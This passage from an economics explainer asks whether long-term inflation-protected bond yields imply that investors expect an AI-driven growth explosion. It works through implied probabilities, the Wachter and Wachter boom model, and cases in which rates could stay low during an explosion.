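With impatience ρ of 2% and curvature η of 2, expected growth of 30% a year implies a real interest rate of 62%. Chow and his co-authors add that expecting AI to kill everyone would also raise rates, since savings would then be worthless. They argue that low long-term rates show investors expect neither outcome soon.

According to Wachter and Wachter, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid 2.7% a year in mid-2026. That is far below 62%, so investors as a group cannot be confident that an explosion will make everyone richer within the next few years.

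#### How much a small chance would matter

The test says less about whether investors see a moderate chance of an explosion. Suppose people believe there is a probability p that, within 30 years, they will be so rich that another dollar hardly matters to them. A bond that makes a single payment after 30 years is then useful only if the explosion does not happen, so its price falls by a fraction p. Spread over 30 years, the lower price raises the yearly yield by

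−ln(1 − p) / 30

If the yield would otherwise be 2%, the results are:

| Chance of an explosion within 30 years | Yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 9.7% |

A yield of 2.7% corresponds to a probability of about 19%, but this estimate depends on what the yield would be if investors ignored AI, which nobody knows. If it would be 1%, the implied probability is 40%, and if it would be 2.7%, zero. The usual rule is little help in estimating this yield, because with ρ = 2%, η = 2 and ordinary growth of 2% a year, it predicts 6%, more than twice the actual yield.

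Bonds with earlier payments are a better test of whether investors expect an explosion soon. A 10% chance of one within ten years would raise a ten-year yield by about one percentage point. Even that increase would be hard to attribute to AI, because inflation, government borrowing and central bank policy also move interest rates. The 30-year yield was below zero in 2021 and has risen a great deal since, but central banks raised rates over the same period to fight inflation.

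#### Risk and safe bonds

Wachter and Wachter find that safe interest rates may rise very little even if people expect AI to speed up growth. In their long-run model, a productivity boom has a 4% chance of arriving each year, and growth in the AI sector averages about 7% a year. They derive the 4% from share prices. Because shares are expensive relative to dividends, investors must expect dividends to grow quickly. (Companies also pay shareholders by buying back shares, so total profits may grow more slowly than dividends per share.)

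With moderate aversion to risk, the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because people value safe bonds as a source of money if the boom fails to arrive. The extra return that investors demand on shares rises by about three percentage points if AI comes to dominate the economy, because shares pay best when people are already rich. Faster growth would also make it easier for governments to repay their debts. Wachter and Wachter estimate that this could lower American bond yields by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, offsetting much of the rise in the safe rate.

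The model shows that investors could expect a substantial AI boom without that expectation showing up in bond yields. However, it concerns growth of 7%, not 30%, so it does not establish that rates would stay low if people were confident of a growth explosion.

#### Explosions that leave interest rates low

Some investors may expect a growth explosion but be unable to move the market. To profit from a future rise in interest rates, they would have to bet against long-term bonds and perhaps wait years for others to agree with them. They may also care little about the profit if they expect everyone to become rich or die.

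Interest rates may also stay low during some growth explosions. Growth of 30% a year that came entirely from new goods would be compatible with a real rate of 2%, equal to the rate of impatience. The real rate also falls to 2% in the earlier two-sector example, where machines multiply while consumption levels off. Inflation-protected bonds pay out according to consumer prices, so their yields would barely reflect a boom in machines that hardly raised consumption.
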